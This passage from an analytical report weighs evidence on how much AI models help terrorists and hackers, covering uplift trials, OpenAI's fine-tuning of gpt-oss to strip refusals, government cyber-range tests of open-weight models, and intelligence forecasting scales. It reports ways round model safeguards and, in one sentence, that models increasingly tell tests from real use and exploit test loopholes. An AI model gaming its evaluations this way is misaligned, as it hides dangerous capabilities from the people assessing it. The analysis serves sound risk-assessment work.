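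Fishman (2026) and Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, think this kind of reassurance overlooks ordinary violence. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman, who used to run Facebook's work against terrorist organisations, argues that terrorists can make do with weaker models because they accept crude targeting and often attack undefended places. Open-weight models are good enough for many of these tasks and get less scrutiny than the leading hosted ones. Fishman expects attacks with AI-assisted weapons, probably drones, within a few years. He discloses that his company sells safety services to AI developers.

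In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Brobst accuses AI companies of concentrating on weapons of mass destruction while guns and conventional explosives kill thousands of people every year. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five dead, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. He is right that making a common type of attack slightly more effective could kill more people than greatly improving one that almost never happens.

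Brobst's comparison is less convincing as evidence about AI. The Boston bombers had instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. The Oklahoma City bombers had manuals too, but by his own account they had also learned from military training, which a chatbot can't reproduce. His main remedy, making hosted models stricter about translating weapons manuals, has a similar weakness. Freely available models already translate well, so a careful group could switch to one of those.

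CSIS and Brobst disagree mainly about what stops attackers. Both observe that many plots fail through incompetence and poor logistics. Brobst concludes that better information would let some of them succeed, while CSIS in effect argues that stress, inexperience and a lack of trusted helpers would still cause many to fail. The Palm Springs bombing supports CSIS on one point, because the bomber relied on another person for much of his material. But some failed bombers had the material and built the device incorrectly, and a patient adviser might well have helped them. Brobst's argument is therefore stronger for bombs than for stabbings, and strongest for people who already have materials and some practical skill.

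Neither side has much direct evidence about altered models. ChatGPT is the only chatbot identified in the table's cases, but it is also the kind of tool whose use leaves records with a company. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026, so supply is plentiful, but the count doesn't show who downloads them. Broekaert and Clarke mention analysts who suspect that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel uses open models to modify drones, but say this needs more evidence.

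### Two errors in forecasting

One common error is to assume that whatever is possible will be tried. Forecasters who make it usually describe what a technology can do and predict that terrorists will use it, without saying which group would want it or why that group would give up a method that works. Analysts have discussed self-driving car bombs for years, but Broekaert and Clarke know of no attack that used one. They say that people who earlier warned about virtual reality also failed to consider how the Islamic State adopts technology. An assessor can avoid the error by asking what the actor would use if AI didn't exist. If the answer is a van or a knife, the assessor needs to identify some advantage AI would have over it before concluding that the actor would use AI.

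Analysts can also make the opposite error and assume that something will not happen because nobody has seen it yet. In 2007 Fishman and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media. Three years later the group was adopting it in earnest. The terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, quoted by Broekaert and Clarke, admits he dismissed early concerns about drones. He and others had pictured terrorists copying large American military aircraft, which the United States could easily shoot down. The Islamic State instead adapted small commercial drones. Analysts make this error when they treat the current number of cases as a ceiling, or consider only how their own side would use the tool.

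An absence of known cases is stronger evidence that actors aren't using AI when such cases are likely to come to light. Suppose AI helped in ten plots, and each had a one in ten chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 35 percent, so the absence of reports would be weak evidence. If each had an even chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be only about 0.1 percent, and the absence of reports would be strong evidence that there weren't ten such plots. Police who seize a suspect's phone in Vienna may recover a chatbot history, but they are much less likely to learn of a private model on a laptop in the Sahel.

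Broekaert and Clarke go too far in the other direction when they write that the small number of known plots reflects limited visibility and not an absence of plots. Either few plots or poor visibility would produce a small number, so the number alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

A rising count of cases involving AI is also ambiguous. As more people use chatbots in place of search engines, more attackers will too. Wells predicted in 2025 that AI would for this reason appear more often in terrorism investigations even if terrorists had found no new use for it. An assessor can partly correct for this by comparing suspects with other people of the same age and country. If 60 percent of young men use chatbots every week and 60 percent of young male suspects do as well, the figures don't show that suspects are especially drawn to AI. The figures don't rule out harm, because chatbots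 may still help a few of their users to kill.

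## Testing how much a model adds to an actor's ability

Investigators can often establish that a suspect consulted a chatbot, but they can seldom tell whether he would have failed without it. Testers study this question by experimenting with the model. They give it automated questions and tasks, ask experts to probe it, or run uplift trials, which compare how well people perform with and without it. The choice of method matters because the results of each apply to a different kind of actor.

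### What each kind of test assumes about the user

In an automated test, a program gives the model questions or practice tasks and marks the results. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory work, written by virologists with doctorates, according to Zhang. Such tests are easy to repeat, so they are the usual way to compare one model with the next. But the question's writer has already worked out what to ask and put it in technical terms, which a beginner may be unable to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* ("LLM" stands for large language model), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), points out that people often treat the scores as a forecast of what novices could achieve. The scores are better evidence about users with some training.

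In some automated hacking tests, the tester gives the model a goal and a way into a simulated network, then leaves it to work alone. The actor in this case needs only a target, the money to run the model, and very little skill.

In expert probing, also called red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and test how much the model helps them. They represent a skilled actor, such as a scientist in a state weapons programme. The result depends heavily on which specialists take part and what resources they have. The specialists who probed Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic thought it could speed up research but not produce truly novel insights, according to Zhang. Another team might have asked better questions or defined "novel" less strictly.

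An uplift trial is the only one of these methods with a comparison group, and its results apply to people like its participants. Such trials are slow and expensive, and most of those before 2026 involved ten people or fewer.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored roughly zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20 percent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model outscored the experts after OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and trained it further in biology. Testing only the original model would have measured its willingness to answer, which anyone who downloads the weights can change.

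Testers try to measure what a model can do with its guardrails off. Hong and colleagues gave their participants models without the usual safety classifiers. Anthropic did the same in its own trials, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). CAISI, the American government's testing centre, switches off the filters around closed American models but leaves their trained refusals in place, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its scores may therefore slightly understate what these models could do for an attacker who has also removed the refusals.

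Testers need a separate test, with the guardrails left on, to measure how easily somebody can get past them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on known software flaws, because those tasks had no stated criminal purpose. CAISI treats such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests cover only what a user can achieve through prompts.

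### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of what models add to practical work in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

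Participants worked on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to choose the right materials from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 model users completed the required set of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). The difference is too small to be meaningful, since two more successes among the model users would have reversed it. On growing cells alone, 68.8 percent of the model users succeeded and 55.3 percent of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was larger, and statistically significant, among participants who attended nearly every session.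 Model users also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for all but one of them, a greater share of model users than of the others reached the step.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

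The trial was too small because fewer participants succeeded than its designers had expected. They had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model users would complete the central tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. About 95 percent of the people given the models failed, which is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a twofold improvement.

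### A trial on paper and on screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with models of the same generation. (This is not the Zhang who devised the taxonomy of threat actors.) A team from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities tested novices on eight sets of written and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each.

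The team reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. Accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and just over 17 percent with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large gain, and even the low end of the uncertainty range is well above no effect.

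On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without them, while experts scored 22.2 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the results don't show that a novice with a model performs as well as a virologist with one.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 60.5 percent alone, while novices using models scored 42.2 percent. Some novices apparently overruled correct answers or asked poor questions, so people who had learned to use the models well might have gained more.

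The advantage disappeared in one long virology task, where participants in both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. Those with models scored 0.53 out of 1 and those without scored 0.58. An incomplete prompt and some refusals also affected this task, so the result is weak evidence by itself. It suggests that models helped novices on other tasks partly by finding the right source for them.

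Zhang and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion about guardrails. They found that 89.6 percent of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safety techniques hardly mitigate dangerous use. But some of these participants may never have encountered a safeguard, because many questions of this type concern ordinary laboratory problems that a model has little reason to refuse. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, only one of four sets of biology questions led to substantial refusals.

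### Knowledge, hands-on skill and materials

Anthropic's smaller trials show the same contrast between planning and practical work. In one, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who had Claude scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those who had only the internet. In a 2024 laboratory pilot, Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but the pilot had only eight participants, and all of them did surprisingly well.

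| Trial | Task | Result with a model | What participants did not have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Five tasks in a real laboratory | No significant gain in completing the central three | Buy materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written questions and computer tasks | Accuracy rose from about 5 to over 17 percent | Any physical work |
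| Anthropic, planning trial | Write a plan within two days | Much better plans | Carry out the plan |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot | Basic laboratory procedures | No sign of a gain | Anything advanced |

Novices' lack of practical skill only partly explains these results, because some of the failures in the laboratory came from errors in the models' knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because it depends on a practised eye and careful handling, but more than half of the people without a model managed it. The model users had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that later models may not repeat.

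Other obstacles seem to lie outside the models. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a written description. Neither of the large trials tested whether a novice could find a place to work or obtain materials without alerting a supplier. In terms of Zhang's taxonomy, Hong's participants had almost no domain knowledge but had the infrastructure of a university. They also worked alone, so the trial did not test what a group could do by dividing the work.

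A calculation with invented figures shows how help with planning alone affects the chance of success. Suppose an untrained person has a 5 percent chance of forming a workable plan, a 10 percent chance of then getting the materials and a 5 percent chance of then doing the laboratory work. The chance of completing all three steps is 1 in 4,000. A model that raises the chance of forming a workable plan to 17 percent, and changes nothing else, raises the overall chance to about 1 in 1,200. Both chances rise 3.4 times, but the person will still almost certainly fail. If the model also helps with the laboratory work, the two gains multiply.

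### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

None of these trials tried to measure the most a determined expert could get out of a model. OpenAI needed that estimate before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues asked how capable an attacker could make the model in biology and hacking, and whether those capabilities would exceed what people could already get elsewhere.

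OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They altered the model as this attacker would, then compared the altered version with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and with open-weight models from three Chinese developers.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and the altered model still scored below o3. On simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

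Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability that was already openly available, but would not significantly advance it. They also noted that o3 itself was below OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means meaningful help for novices trying to create known threats.

OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in this answer. But the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same extra training. This is one of the study's main weaknesses, and it works against OpenAI's interest by making gpt-oss look further ahead of those models than it probably was. Other weaknesses could lead the study to understate the danger, since the training data were limited, the model had only basic tools, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that small increases can add up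 over many releases.

The study assessed one model in August 2025, and its comparisons are now badly out of date. At that time, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through a simulated network without hints. By December 2026, an open-weight model could take over whole simulated networks that had antivirus software running. The networks differed, so nobody can calculate the exact improvement, but it is clearly very large. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little is therefore no evidence that later open-weight models add little.

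### Government tests and the gap in months

Much of the evidence about those later models comes from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by matching an open-weight model to a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between their releases. Defenders can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best.

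AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses two types of hacking test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems that suit a data analyst to ones that need ten years' experience in security. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. On these tests, AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about 8 months behind the frontier in overall ability.

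The newest result is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, dated 8 December 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new ranges, the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
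|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (CAISI) | Leading models of about 8 months earlier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on a range (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
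| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long attacks on new ranges (AISI) | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to release, 5 to publication of the weights |

The best current estimate for hacking is therefore about four to seven months. The range reflects real differences between tasks, so an assessor should use the figure for the task that matters to the actor. Outside government, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the leading American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

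Danger can also rise rapidly while the gap stays steady, because both kinds of model are improving. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was well behind the best American models. On a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests with known flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models gained it in about 20. Three months later, Moonshot released a model that matched Mythos 5 on ranges with stronger defences.

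Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 performed similarly, but there were too few tests to rank them. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, Kimi completed one cyber range in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two of ten. Neither completed the hardest range. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. If failed attempts cost about the same, one success costs about $140 in total at a success rate of three in ten.

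AISI did not have to remove any guardrails to get these results, because Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks. There is therefore little reason to ask who can remove this model's safeguards when assessing the risk of hacking, since an actor needs only the computing power to run it and a motive to attack.

Developers' own claims are a poor substitute for these tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have been in GLM-5.2's training data.

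Most of the differences between the ranges and real networks make an attack easier. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the goal that its designers deliberately included. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to steal or buy. After Kimi K3 completed this range in one of ten attempts, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if somebody directed it and gave it access. Many small firms fit that description, including the one that the novice in the earlier example wanted to extort.

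None of these tests has a comparison group of people working without the model. This hardly matters when the user is a novice, because somebody with no training would get almost nowhere on The Last Ones without help, so nearly all of the model's progress counts as uplift. The lack of a comparison matters a great deal for an experienced intelligence service, because its hackers could complete the range unaided and the tests don't measure how much time or money the model would save them.

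### Mythos and the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, raised the most concern about hacking. AISI found that, when testers directed it and gave it network access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take professionals days. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many tests and had been released without causing a disaster.

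*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to do something the software should not allow. An attacker who starts with nothing must be able to do both.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. Even the low end of that range is above the trend, so Mythos Preview's jump is well supported. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The two models had looked closer than they were because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and several tests were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

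The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. It is unclear how much of this rise the new model caused, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so far more people and computers were searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI cites a start-up's claim that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

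Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides a rare comparison because its maintainers had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. The result doesn't settle whether it is better, because curl is only one program and had been examined so heavily that there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantage in searching for flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

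Measuring the gain properly would require testing an older model and Mythos with the same budget and on the same code. Until someone does that, an assessor can say with confidence that Mythos made it easier to turn a known flaw into an attack. This most helps an actor who watches for published fixes and attacks organisations that have not installed them. It is unclear whether Mythos also gives that actor many more secret flaws.

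### Why a reassuring result can mislead

A finding of little or no uplift quickly becomes outdated. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released better models by the time its results appeared in February 2026. A planning trial in 2023 found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with models and plans they wrote with only the internet. Anthropic ran a similar trial with its 2025 models and found a large difference.

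Results also depend on who takes part. Hong's participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with models never gave the models a picture of their work. A group with more practice might have done better, although the participants who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the others. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so a group with no background in biology might have done worse with or without the models.

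A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish the two and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This is a greater problem for automated tests than for a trial in which people use the model for weeks on real work.

Even a well-run test can miss rare successes. If none of the 77 model users in the laboratory had completed the central tasks, the true success rate for people like them could still have been almost 4 percent, by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten such people would succeed is about one in three, and nearly 400 of ten thousand would be expected to succeed.

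David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic wrote the same month that clearly ruling out the next level of danger might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its existing methods, as Zhang reports.

A negative result is still useful if the testers say how large an effect they could have missed, as Hong and colleagues did. Readers can then tell whether a trial found no effect because there was none or because the trial was too small to detect it. Developers also have to decide how to respond to inconclusive tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

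## Stating how likely misuse is, and checking the judgement later

Developers and ministers who receive an inconclusive test result still have to decide what to do, so they ask how likely an attack is. Analysts estimate the likelihood by combining evidence about an actor's intent with evidence about what the model adds, and they usually express it in words. Readers can take the same word to mean quite different probabilities, so intelligence agencies have set fixed meanings for the common ones.

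### The British and American scales

British analysts use a probability yardstick, a table that ties seven terms to ranges of probability. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), they avoid figures such as 55 percent because most of their evidence isn't quantitative, and a figure would look more exact than it is. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies. The directive permits two sets of terms and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them.

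| British term | Range | Nearest American terms | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40 to under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
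| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95 to under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who puts the chance at 37 percent has to choose between the range above and the range below. The American scale has no such gaps, and it includes a term for an even chance, which the British scale lacks.

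The US and UK scales differ most in the middle. A 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK one, and a minister would probably react very differently to those two phrases. An agency that reuses an ally's judgement should therefore find the percentage range behind the ally's phrase and choose the matching term on its own scale.

### How analytic confidence differs from likelihood

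Likelihood is how probable an event is, while analytic confidence reflects the quality of the evidence for that judgement. Suppose an analyst thinks it likely that a gang will buy an altered model. If police have the gang's messages to a seller, the analyst may have high confidence. If the only source is an informant with a mixed record, the analyst might still say "likely" but with low confidence, and one new report could overturn the judgement.

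British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. They then explain in writing what remains uncertain and, where possible, how to reduce that uncertainty. Forecasts about AI more than a few months ahead should rarely get a high rating, because even excellent evidence about today's models soon goes out of date.

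Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse them, but the two are still connected. In a paper written in 2019, the American National Intelligence University (2024) gives the example of an analyst who says that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow and then admits to low confidence, which makes no sense because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty.

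The same paper describes agencies that disagreed about what confidence levels measured, and analysts who seemed to choose "moderate" for most of their work. A label that rarely changes gives the reader almost no information, so the explanation that goes with it is more useful. For example, a police chief who learns that a judgement depends on one informant knows to ask for a second source.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

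The NCSC's May 2025 assessment of AI and hacking shows how an agency uses the yardstick. Under Directive 203, American analysts should name, where appropriate, the indicators that would change a judgement. The NCSC, a British agency, isn't bound by the directive and named none in this assessment, so the indicators in the last column of the table are this report's suggestions.

| Judgement | Term and range | Evidence that would have lowered or raised it |
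|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain: 95% or more | Lower: attacks stay level although attackers use AI heavily |
| AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027 | Almost certain: 95% or more | Lower: attackers take as long as before to exploit a newly published flaw |
| More states and other groups gain AI tools for intrusion | Highly likely: 80–90% | Lower: seized computers show that only experienced groups have working tools |
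| Skilled criminals concentrate on getting around safeguards so that they can sell AI tools as a service | Highly likely: 80–90% | Lower: test purchases show that most sellers deliver nothing that works |
| AI improves existing methods of attack instead of creating new ones | Highly likely: 80–90% | Lower: investigators repeatedly meet attacks of an unfamiliar type |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility: 40 to under 50% | Higher: AI-assisted test teams break into such systems more easily each year |
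| Somebody develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely: 25–35% | Higher: a model completes a whole attack on a well-defended practice network |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance: 5% or less | Higher: makers of common software build it in for free |

The NCSC also thought it almost certain that some systems would keep pace with AI-enabled threats while many others fell behind, that installing AI would give attackers more targets, and that poor security would help them. It is hard to see how any of these could have proved false. Five of the agency's six key judgements use the term "almost certain", which is safe but not very informative. Directive 203 tells American analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". By that standard, the forecast about fully automated attacks was the most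 valuable in the document, because events could plainly prove it wrong.

The judgement about critical systems applies only if defences lag, so its range isn't the overall chance that those systems become more vulnerable. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that defences would lag, a 45 percent chance of greater vulnerability if they did, and no chance of it otherwise. The overall chance would be 27 percent, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick rather than a "realistic possibility".

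The published assessment gives no confidence ratings, so readers can't tell which of its "almost certain" judgements rest on intercepted plans and which rest on general reasoning about technology.

### The record of the May 2025 assessment

Much of the forecast has come true. As the agency expected, the range of attackers has widened to include people like the students and the lone activist in Anthropic's 2026 cases, and their techniques weren't entirely new. The agency also expected criminals to sell products like Xanthorox, a service that relied on jailbroken commercial models.

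The NCSC also thought it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview and its successors have since made that judgement look right. By June 2026, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) was advising network defenders on managing the flaws that such models can discover. The OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) reports that the British NCSC had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates.

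Automation came sooner than the NCSC thought probable. Google announced an AI-run intrusion in November 2026. Whether it contradicts the NCSC's forecast depends on the word "advanced", which the agency didn't define. The attackers' tools were easy to spot, so the forecast could still hold if "advanced" is read strictly. But the agency had added that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop", and that now looks wrong for at least some attacks.

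Forecasters often score such judgements by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

score = (probability − outcome)²

The middle of the "unlikely" range is 30 percent. If Google's case counts, the NCSC scores 0.49 on this judgement, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50 percent. If nothing that counts happens before the deadline, it scores 0.09. One result is weak evidence of an agency's skill, since events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten. A fair test would need dozens of judgements at each level of likelihood, and the NCSC has published too few that can be scored.

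The deadline is also unclear, because the agency wrote both "to 2027" and "by 2027", which could mean the start or the end of that year.

The speed of progress also surprised the government's own testers. They measure how long a person would need to do the hacking tasks that a model can complete alone. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 they shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The change raised the implied growth in task length over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The NCSC had correctly warned in May 2025 that "technical surprise is likely", but it did not say where to expect it.

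Several judgements are too vague to score. The NCSC gave no measure of how vulnerable critical systems were in 2025, so nobody can show that they have become more vulnerable. It also wrote that only highly capable states could harness the "full potential" of AI in advanced operations, but a defender of that claim could always answer that the activist and the students had used only part of that potential.

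### The record of the January 2024 assessment

The NCSC's earlier forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the two years from January 2024. It included a table of how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an intrusion. Novices, for example, would get "significant uplift (from low base)" in phishing and other ways of deceiving people. This is easier to check than a general warning because the NCSC specified who would gain and at what, although it never defined "significant".

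The forecast correctly predicted that criminals would use AI for deception, which they now do routinely, and that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to others. It was wrong about how much AI would help attackers after a break-in, or at least about how soon. Its table predicted that AI would give skilled attackers minimal help in moving from machine to machine inside a network, and give novices none. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, within the forecast's two-year period, a model carried out much of this movement.

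The error seems to come from the NCSC's assumption that attackers would need good training data of their own to use AI effectively, which would limit sophisticated uses to a few rich actors. The spies in Anthropic's case used a commercial hosted model. By May 2025 the NCSC instead expected most groups to use or adapt existing models. It wrote that the new assessment "builds on" the old one but didn't list which judgements had changed. Directive 203 requires American analysts to explain such changes, and the same rule would have helped readers of the British assessments.

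The NCSC handled another assumption better by stating it explicitly. It assumed there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI" and warned that one could greatly affect the development of malicious software. A reader in 2026 can therefore see which judgements to revisit first.

The main judgement, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, is hard to check. Jarnecki (2025), commenting on the NCSC's annual review, notes that "highly significant" incidents rose by 50 percent in a year. The NCSC had said in 2024 that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can increase for many reasons, so a rise is poor evidence of AI's role. A better indicator would be something that investigators rarely find unless attackers have used AI, such as instructions for an AI agent on a seized server.

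The assessment's time frames were inconsistent. It said advanced uses were unlikely "before 2025", and no public case from 2024 contradicts that. Elsewhere it referred to "the next two years", "the next eighteen months" and "to 2025 and beyond". The last has no end date, so a forecast that uses it can never be proved wrong.

The NCSC's newest forecast is somewhat easier to check because it specifies a method, a target and a year. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports a June lecture by the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne. The agency now thinks that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. The forecast gives no number for "at scale", but Horne gave a baseline of more than 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its supporting organisations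 in the year to May 2026, with states believed to be behind about 75 percent of them.

### Forecasts with thresholds and dates

Some researchers write their forecasts as questions with a definite answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports survey answers collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

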